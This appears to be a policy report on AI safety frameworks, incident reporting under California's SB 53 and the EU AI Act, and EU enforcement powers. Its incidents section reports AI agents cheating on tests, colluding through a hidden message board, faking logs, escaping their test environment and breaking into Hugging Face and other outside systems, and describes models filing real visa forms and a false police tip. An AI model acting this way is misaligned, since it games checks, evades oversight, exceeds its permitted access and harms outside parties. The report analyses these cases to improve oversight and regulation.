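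The published scores are a poor guide to legal compliance because many of them are for documents that were voluntary or have since been replaced. The highest score, 34%, went to version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document that Anthropic has since replaced. Stelling and colleagues chose it over the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which was written for regulators, because it was more comprehensive. OpenAI's score predates the framework the company published for California's law in May 2026. By July 2026, six of the twelve companies had replaced the documents that the researchers graded. Nobody seems to have published comparable scores for the current legal frameworks.

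Europe's code is more specific than SB 53 about what a framework should contain, and Stelling and colleagues note that some of the code's provisions resemble their criteria. But they didn't map the criteria to the provisions, so their percentages don't measure compliance with the code either.

People also disagree about what frameworks are for. If a framework mainly helps a company learn to manage unfamiliar risks, vague and changeable language may be sensible, since a rigid promise made too early can distort later judgement. If it is meant to let outsiders hold the company to account, the same language prevents them from doing so. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn. SB 53 and the code of practice, however, rely on them for accountability.

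### Detecting changes between versions

A reader who sees only the current framework can't tell what the company has removed. Zhu's figures for unannounced changes, 64% on a strict standard and 30% on a lenient one, come from comparing the old framework, the new framework, and the company's own account of what it had changed.

Zhu listed each commitment in the old version and looked for its counterpart in the new one. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its force didn't. Zhu then checked each material change against the company's account of the changes.

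Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and those eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts clearly identified 140 of the changes, mentioned only the general subject of another 134, and left out 118. The strict rate counts the last two groups as unannounced.

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. The 2025 version kept only a clause that left the decision about outside evaluation to OpenAI. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

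Anthropic was candid about the biggest change in its February 2026 framework revision but left some smaller ones out of its account. Stelling and colleagues praise the revision as proof that a company can revise its framework openly, because Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally. But Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision, and Anthropic's account didn't mention 27 of them, even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

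Companies replaced nine framework files without changing the version number, mostly to fix typos or links. But Meta's replacement in March 2025 narrowed the scope of its whole framework from models that match or exceed the best available to only those that exceed them.

#### Are the frameworks getting weaker?

Zhu classed 75% of the changes to existing commitments as weakening, removing or relocating them. That figure may make the trend look worse than it is. It excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu also counted commitments as weaker when they had become stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

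The finding that companies announce weaker commitments less often than stronger ones holds mainly under the strict standard, where the gap is wide. Under the lenient standard, companies failed to mention 33% of the weakened commitments and 30% of the strengthened ones. They usually mention the subject of a weakened commitment but are less likely to make clear that they weakened it.

#### How reliable is the coding?

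An AI model, Claude, did the initial coding, and Zhu individually reviewed 244 of its 710 decisions. Three fresh runs of the same model repeated all the coding. Zhu re-examined all 249 cases in which any run differed from the existing codes, and had new copies of the model recode those cases without seeing the earlier answers.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu about which changes were material. On whether the company had announced a change, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, and the other models' strict rates for the sample (52% and 55%) were close to Zhu's 58%.

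The strict figure is safer to cite because it moved only from 67% to 64% during the re-examination, while the lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%. The biggest remaining weakness is that every coder other than Zhu was a version of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study, and all of them followed rules Zhu had written.

#### The 30-day rule

The 252 changes that failed the strict test did not necessarily violate SB 53, which requires companies to publish and justify material changes within 30 days. A general justification may be enough to meet that requirement. The law also applies its materiality test to the framework as a whole, while Zhu applied one to each commitment.

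The rule doesn't seem to have made revisions easier to follow. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions completed before 2026 and 67% in the five completed afterwards, though eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

The European code is slightly stricter. It requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and signatories must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A general summary could probably satisfy the changelog requirement too.

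Publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit would solve most of the problem. Zhu traced one Anthropic revision that came with such a copy. The copy showed all five material changes, while the two written summaries published with it missed or obscured two. Readers of a marked-up copy still have to judge which edits matter, but it is much harder for them to overlook one.

### Measuring openness more broadly

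Frameworks contain promises about future models, while the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers what companies disclose about a model they have already released. Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

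Seven companies prepared their own reports and the researchers compiled the other six, with help from an AI agent that searched for public information. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average was just under 41 points, but scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. A gap that wide suggests that secrecy is largely a choice. Companies were much more willing to report their models' capabilities than the dangers. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Seven disclosed thresholds for unacceptable risk, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked.

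The drop from 58 points in 2024 is only partly due to companies disclosing less. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several of the others harder. All 14 companies also submitted their own reports in 2024, which helps a company's score. AI21 Labs is one company that did disclose less. It reported its model's training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

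The index can't show whether Europe's code of practice made companies more open. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but the index covered models current in May 2025, and companies submitted their reports before the Commission published the code in July. They could still add information in August and September, but most of the difference must reflect which companies chose to sign. IBM's score of 95 alone would raise the average of so few signatories by several points.

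A high score also doesn't mean that a company manages catastrophic risk well. IBM earned many of its points for disclosing things like the cost of its model and the water used to train it.

### Objections to the scores

A company can write an excellent framework and ignore it, so a framework's score doesn't show whether the company follows it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model report. Stelling and colleagues accept this limit but reply that a low score is still informative, because the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. Their reply doesn't extend to high scores, which show only that a company has made good promises. Checking whether it keeps them would require inspecting its internal records.

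Graders also disagree with each other. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the scorecard AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's index for winter 2025, which used 33 indicators across six areas, also rated Google DeepMind higher than Meta. Much of the disagreement arises because the other two scorecards count safety research, model reports and similar work as well as frameworks.

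Other differences come from the graders' choices. If the SaferAI study had left out governance, OpenAI would have scored higher than Anthropic, 33% to 29%, and G42 would have fallen behind Meta and Google DeepMind. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. xAI's statement that it "may temporarily" shut down a system earned the same 50% as OpenAI's much firmer commitment to halt development. The companies' ranking therefore deserves less weight than the gaps that nearly all of their frameworks share, and the graders' published reasoning is more useful than the total scores.

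A third worry is that scoring may penalise candour. A company that makes many specific promises gives graders more to criticise and more chances to find that it has backed away from one. In Zhu's study, Anthropic accounts for 42% of the changes behind the headline rate, partly because it publishes so much. xAI has no rate because it published no account of its revisions.

Stelling and colleagues reply that exposing companies to liability for their promises is part of what frameworks are for. Their method rewards specific commitments, and for some criteria it gives credit for outside audits in place of firm public promises. The transparency index rewards openness even more directly, since companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. This mostly answers the objection for the scorecards, though not for SB 53, which penalises a company for breaking a specific promise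 but not for declining to make one.

### Three fallacies about disclosure

Even a well-written and accurate disclosure may achieve little. Shen and colleagues describe three mistakes lawmakers make when they require companies to disclose training data. In each case, lawmakers assume that one step will automatically follow from another. All three mistakes also apply to safety frameworks.

The first mistake, which the researchers call the specification gap, is to assume that the information a law requires serves the law's purpose. An author may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book, but California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires only a general statement about whether the data includes copyrighted work. Google states that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". The author would need a right to ask whether a particular text was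 in the data, which no law yet gives her. SB 53 has a similar gap, because a description of a company's approach may not tell a reader whether the company would release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

Lawmakers also tend to assume that companies will comply with the law. This is the enforcement gap, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with American food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels later stopped random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

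AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure might help a copyright holder bring a lawsuit that would cost the company far more, so the company could rationally decide to say as little as possible. SB 53 has stronger enforcement because it puts the Attorney General in charge and allows much larger fines. But proving that a company skipped a promised test would usually require evidence from inside the company.

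The last mistake, which the researchers call the impact gap, is to assume that accurate information changes behaviour. Readers may not understand a disclosure, or may have no better product to switch to. Companies may also respond in unintended ways. When American law began requiring sesame on allergen labels, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much sesame was less risky for producers than declaring too little.

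Few people are likely to choose a chatbot by reading its developer's safety framework. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend designing disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret the documents for everyone else. They also recommend requiring a common format so that these readers can compare companies. Safety frameworks have no common format. To compare twelve of them, Stelling and colleagues read just over 100 pages of company policy and wrote more than 100,000 words of notes.

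## What regulators learned from the 2026 incidents

The summer of 2026 was the first real test of the duty to report incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. A California official said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. OpenAI notified the European authorities, although it is unclear whether the AI Act required it to. The public learned about the break-in from Hugging Face, and five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

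### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many of the agents looked online for the answers instead of solving the problems. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and shared what they discovered. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied some private data. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on 9 July, also took part.

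| Date in 2026 | Who learned | What they learned | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and there had been forbidden internet access | Its own observation |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were probing the internal network | A security alert |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | An alert after the service failed |
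| By 16 July | Hugging Face, then the public | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The agents were probably OpenAI's | A new alert at OpenAI, then a comparison of evidence |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were responsible | OpenAI |
| Date unclear | EU authorities | The same | A notice from OpenAI |
| By 10 August | Cal OES | Enough to judge whether the attack was reportable | Apparently OpenAI's public statements |
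| 26 August | The public | The earlier warnings, and how the agents had behaved | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June, after which on-call staff decided the test could continue. When OpenAI found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service, it tightened access and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board their colleagues had noticed in May.

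On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Other companies found out even later. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other online services, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners directly.

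### Why California did not require a report

SB 53's two deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, of which the act recognises four kinds. A report to Cal OES is due within 15 days of discovery, and a warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury is due within 24 hours.

| What counts under SB 53 | Did the attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
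| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of property damage | No. The harm was far smaller |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

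Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson for the office later said the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Neither statement, as reported, explains how the office applied the four categories. Snow's conclusion is clearly right for three of them, which apply only after people have been hurt or the damage is enormous.

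The fourth is harder to dismiss. Some agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which is deception. The act makes an exception only for evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure whether models could find and exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

That leaves the question of whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which suggests that it did. But OpenAI also reported that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. It could therefore argue that the attack revealed a badly contained experiment, not a greater danger to the public. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident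 Reporting Provisions*, by the legal research group LawAI, objects that no developer can make this judgement with confidence.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the main model, because the duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI described its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but LawAI found that public data did not show whether it exceeded that threshold. Snow's remark is an official's reading of the law, and no court has ruled on the question.

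If the attack had qualified, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" it. If that was 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a report would have been due on 4 August. If it was 5 July, when OpenAI found the takeover of its internal service, the report would have been due on 20 July, the day before OpenAI told the public.

A report filed on time might still have given the state very little information. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, provides for a report with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the three state laws don't specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence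 the developer must keep. OpenAI's published account of the attack ran to more than 30 pages, far more than SB 53 would have required.

No federal law fills this gap. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes several general laws that might apply to an AI incident. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to notify people when certain personal data leaks. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour does not affect investors, consumers or personal data.

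### Why OpenAI reported the attack in Europe

The AI Act obliges providers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", and defines them as events that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

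These categories fit the attack almost as badly as California's. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) finds that only harm to property could plausibly apply. But "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. Legislators wrote the definition for AI systems such as medical devices or hiring tools before they added the rules for general-purpose models, and they never adapted it.

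The European Commission has tried to fix this in guidelines that interpret the act. They count "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, and their examples include cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. The code of practice similarly requires signatories to report such a breach if their model's involvement led to it, directly or indirectly. OpenAI signed the code, so it had promised to report incidents of this kind whether or not the act's own definition covers them. Meta, which did not sign, has only the act and the Commission's non-binding guidelines to go by.

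It was also unclear whether the act covered the models. It applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the research model behind most of the attack. Herbosch thinks the case for a duty to report is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was about to release it when the episode began and the definition includes indirect causes. If the act covered Sol, a useful report would have had to describe the research model too. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a better argument for not reporting.

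GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified EU authorities. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but neither GovAI nor Herbosch gives the date of the notice. The attack took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The notice is therefore good evidence that a cooperative company will report an incident of this size even when the law is ambiguous. It is much weaker evidence about smaller incidents or less cooperative companies.

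OpenAI's own record gives some reason for doubt. In May its agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library, with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI apparently did not report this to the AI Office. Herbosch thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why.

### The other incidents and how they came out

The attack on Hugging Face was followed by a run of disclosures about other incidents, several of which had happened earlier.

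| Incident | How it came out | Known report under an AI disclosure law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face announced the break-in, then OpenAI admitted responsibility | Yes, to EU authorities |
| OpenAI: harmful packages on RubyGems, May | Came to light after the Hugging Face attack | No |
| OpenAI (alleged): takeover of a German website, May | Reuters reported it in September | None known |
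| OpenAI: breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June | The Australian government learned of it in September | OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |
| Anthropic: break-ins at three companies during hacking tests | Anthropic announced them | None known |
| Meta: unauthorised access to another organisation's systems | Meta announced it | None known |
| Anthropic: malicious code sent to a real software project, July | The UK AI Security Institute, which was running the test, published it | None known |
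| Anthropic: 20 visa applications filed on a live US government site, May and August | Anthropic told the government and announced it in October | None known |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic told the police in October | None known |

Only the first of these incidents is known to have produced a report under an AI disclosure law. Cal OES may have received others in confidence, but Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover the German incident or the break-ins that Anthropic and Meta disclosed. According to GovAI's brief, the public found out through independent researchers, AI companies, their victims and government testers. The brief mentions no case that became public through a mandatory report.

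Companies volunteered a great deal of information once they were under scrutiny. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October, most of them from May or June. The disclosures were a gain in openness, but they also show that regulators and the public spent much of the summer unaware of incidents that had already happened.

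#### The Medicare breach

The Australian case had the longest known gap between an intrusion and the victim finding out. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it about three months later. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

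Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act generally obliges a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered. A developer could meet every deadline in both laws and still leave that government uninformed, unless one of the regulators passed the warning on.

#### When the clock starts

The two Anthropic incidents show a different weakness. In one, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The government processed none of them.

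In the other incident, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October. Police criticised the delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

A deadline that starts at discovery, like SB 53's, would have made almost no difference here. Anthropic told the police soon after it found the tip, so it could have met a 15-day limit and still informed them more than two months after the event. The 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois will apply to the incidents their laws cover has the same drawback, because it also starts at discovery. To shorten the full delay between an event and its report, a law would have to address how hard developers must look for incidents.

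### What outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study risks from advanced AI, to examine how its agents had behaved. Two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, in line with its usual policy (METR, 2026).

In a summary of the inquiry's results, Greenblatt (2026), Redwood's chief scientist, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on every problem in the hacking test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring system to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and Mission Local reports that 700 joined the attack. An outside regulator would have wanted to know all of this. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning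 and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry, which covered the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and concentrated on the last week. This left out the first signs of trouble in May and the six days after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had investigated the attack or what it planned to fix.

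The questions the inquiry excluded mattered more than the dates it excluded. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both fell within the 18 days, but the inquiry's scope did not include whether OpenAI responded to them properly. The public knows about those alerts because OpenAI described them in its technical report. Nathan Calvin of Encode praised the researchers' work but said it did not really address "OpenAI's organizational failures".

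The inquiry was limited, but it wasn't a whitewash. The investigators stated its limits openly, and OpenAI could have refused to let them in, since SB 53 gives nobody a right to investigate an incident on a developer's premises. A company that invites outsiders in takes a risk that its competitors can avoid by staying silent. But it would be unreasonable to expect any company to invite an open-ended investigation of its mistakes while it might face legal action over them. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation into the attack.

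METR has asked for much more access in future. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run AI classifiers over training data, for instance to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training. For a deeper inquiry, METR suggests removing parts of the training data and checking whether the behaviour changes. Both would require a developer's continuing cooperation or a law that compels it.

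### How much developers should have to report

There are reasonable arguments for a narrow reporting duty. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and the attack on Hugging Face, though alarming, wasn't one. A broad duty could also overwhelm the regulator. OpenAI describes cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in all current frontier models, and it searched millions of records of its models' work for the kinds of behaviour seen in the attack. If developers had to report every attempt to get around a control, Cal OES could receive thousands of reports and miss the few that mattered.

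Honest reports also create legal risk for the companies that write them. Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A wider reporting duty could therefore lead companies to file more reports but include less information in each.

Critics reply that a law triggered only by deaths or a billion dollars of damage can't give an early warning. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress at the time, so he had an interest in the comparison. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

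#### Proposals for California and the EU

LawAI proposes replacing judgements about risk with a list of events that a developer can observe. A developer would have to report unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself, or damage to critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was harmed. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those still in training, which would remove the doubt about the 10^26 threshold. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

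This is clearer than the present definition, but the category for circumventing controls is very broad and the most likely to overwhelm the regulator with reports. Limiting the duty to attacks on outsiders would produce far fewer reports, but it would also have excluded the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, which concerned OpenAI's own systems and came before the break-in at Hugging Face. To get early warnings, the state will probably have to accept many reports that turn out not to matter.

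GovAI also wants developers to report incidents in training, evaluation and internal use, as well as near misses, which are events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. It proposes independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on what data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Tracing would have helped in July, when Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. GovAI also suggests testing safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and honestly.

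LawAI proposes stronger investigative powers that would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems involved with help from outside experts, and publish its findings. These powers would do the most to replace access by invitation, because the regulator, rather than the company, would decide which dates and questions to cover.

For Europe, Herbosch recommends that the AI Office state clearly that serious incidents include attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. He would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally if they have a substantial effect in the EU, though he isn't sure the current act allows this. He also suggests that the office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. The code already provides that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing.

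#### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend the law to frontier models in training and evaluation. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and put that organisation's confidential information at risk.

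That definition covers the attack on Hugging Face and probably the Medicare breach. It might not cover the visa applications or the false police tip, because no model seems to have broken through anyone's security in those cases. It also leaves out agents that take over their own developer's systems, as OpenAI's did before and after the attack. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models circumventing internal controls, but requiring those protections would not require developers to report when they fail. The request is still significant because it came from the company with the most incidents to report.

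#### The government's response

California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cites AI agents that worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols. According to LawAI, the order told state agencies to recommend a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a "control incident" broadly. According to Hoefer, the term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face attack would easily qualify. The guidance also covers near misses and recommends that developers preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs. It is closer to what GovAI and LawAI want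 than any of the state laws are.

California published its recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises them as calling for expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations don't amend SB 53, so its four categories remain in force until the legislature changes them.

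## Europe's enforcement powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make providers of general-purpose AI models answer questions, open their models to testing, and fix or withdraw a model. It can fine those that refuse. By early December, it was known to have used only the mildest of these powers, formally requesting information. It had asked more than 30 companies about copyright, and OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their agents.

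### From dialogue to fine

The AI Office, which does most of the European Commission's enforcement work, usually starts with an informal conversation. The later steps are more severe, but the Commission doesn't have to take them one at a time. The AI Board, which represents the member states, and the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, also influence enforcement. According to the Commission, the panel's tasks include alerting the office to systemic risks.

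| Step | Article | What allows it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Optional before each step under Articles 91, 92 and 93 | The AI Office's own choice | Decline |
| Request for information | 91 | A need to assess compliance, or a justified request from the Scientific Panel | Learn the legal basis, purpose and deadline; answer through lawyers |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Insufficient information, or an investigation of systemic risk; the office must consult the Board | Learn the reasons; object to an expert who isn't independent |
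| Order to correct, restrict, withdraw or recall | 93 | A breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | Respond first, except in urgent cases; offer binding commitments |
| Fine | 101 | An intentional or negligent breach, refusal or misleading answer | See and answer preliminary findings; go to court |

#### Dialogue and requests

In a dialogue, the office learns only what the provider is willing to share, and the Commission can't fine a company merely for declining to talk. The office has also opened channels to receive information from whistleblowers and from companies that build on a provider's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

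Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can formally request the documentation that providers must already keep, or any other information it needs to assess compliance, and the provider has to answer. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for any error or omission. The Commission still has to know what to ask for, and it can't easily tell from an answer what the provider left out.

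Mätzler reports that the office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, this is the name for the milder of two kinds of request. A company may leave it unanswered, but risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission seems to be taking a similar approach. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it can follow an unanswered request with a second one, and a company that ignores the second one too risks a fine. Article 91 doesn't distinguish between the two kinds, so giving companies a second chance to answer appears to be the Commission's choice.

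#### Evaluation

The European Commission can check a provider's claims for itself by evaluating the model. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows it to appoint outside experts and to request access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, allows that access to include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Testers may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so a provider can't satisfy a request with a connection too slow for serious testing. It can also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers did.

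None of the American state laws gives a regulator comparable access. But to use its access, the Commission needs people who know how to test frontier models, and Lawfare describes the supply of qualified independent evaluators as thin. Many of them work with the developers, and when the Commission judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could shrink the supply further.

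#### Orders and emergency measures

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so it can't do this based on documents alone. A provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

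A recall would work much better against some companies than others. OpenAI could stop serving a model to European customers, but a developer that has released a model's weights can't retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it has preliminary evidence of a breach and sees an urgent risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

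### What a refusal can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* treats a refusal to cooperate as an offence in its own right. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaks the act's rules on general-purpose models;
- fails to comply with a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
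- denies access for an evaluation.

A company with excellent safeguards could still face a fine for misleading the Commission about them. California's SB 53 also lets the state seek penalties from large developers for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it has no penalty for refusing to answer a regulator's questions, because it creates no general duty to answer them.

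The maximum fine for each of the four offences is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text sets no lower maximum for ignoring requests or denying access, although Lawfare gives one of 1%.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025. The maximum fine in 2026 would be 3% of that, about $12.1 billion, or roughly €10.7 billion at the average exchange rate for 2025. This assumes that the Commission would count the whole group's revenue, as it does in competition cases. A fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, so a slow investigation raises the maximum for a fast-growing company. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with less than €500 million in turnover.

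Actual fines could be far smaller than the maximum. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the code of practice. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The provider's outside lawyers and experts can then see the Commission's file, mostly without redactions. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

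### Models released before August 2025

The Commission can't yet enforce the rules for every model in use. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, for example, so it has until the 2027 deadline to comply for that model. It released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after the cut-off, so it had to comply for that model from the start.

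This gives companies a reason to describe a new release as an update to an old model, which could also excuse some of the missing training-data summaries. The exception matters less as companies retire their older models. It doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, unless Sol counts as a version of a much older model.

### Requests and cases so far

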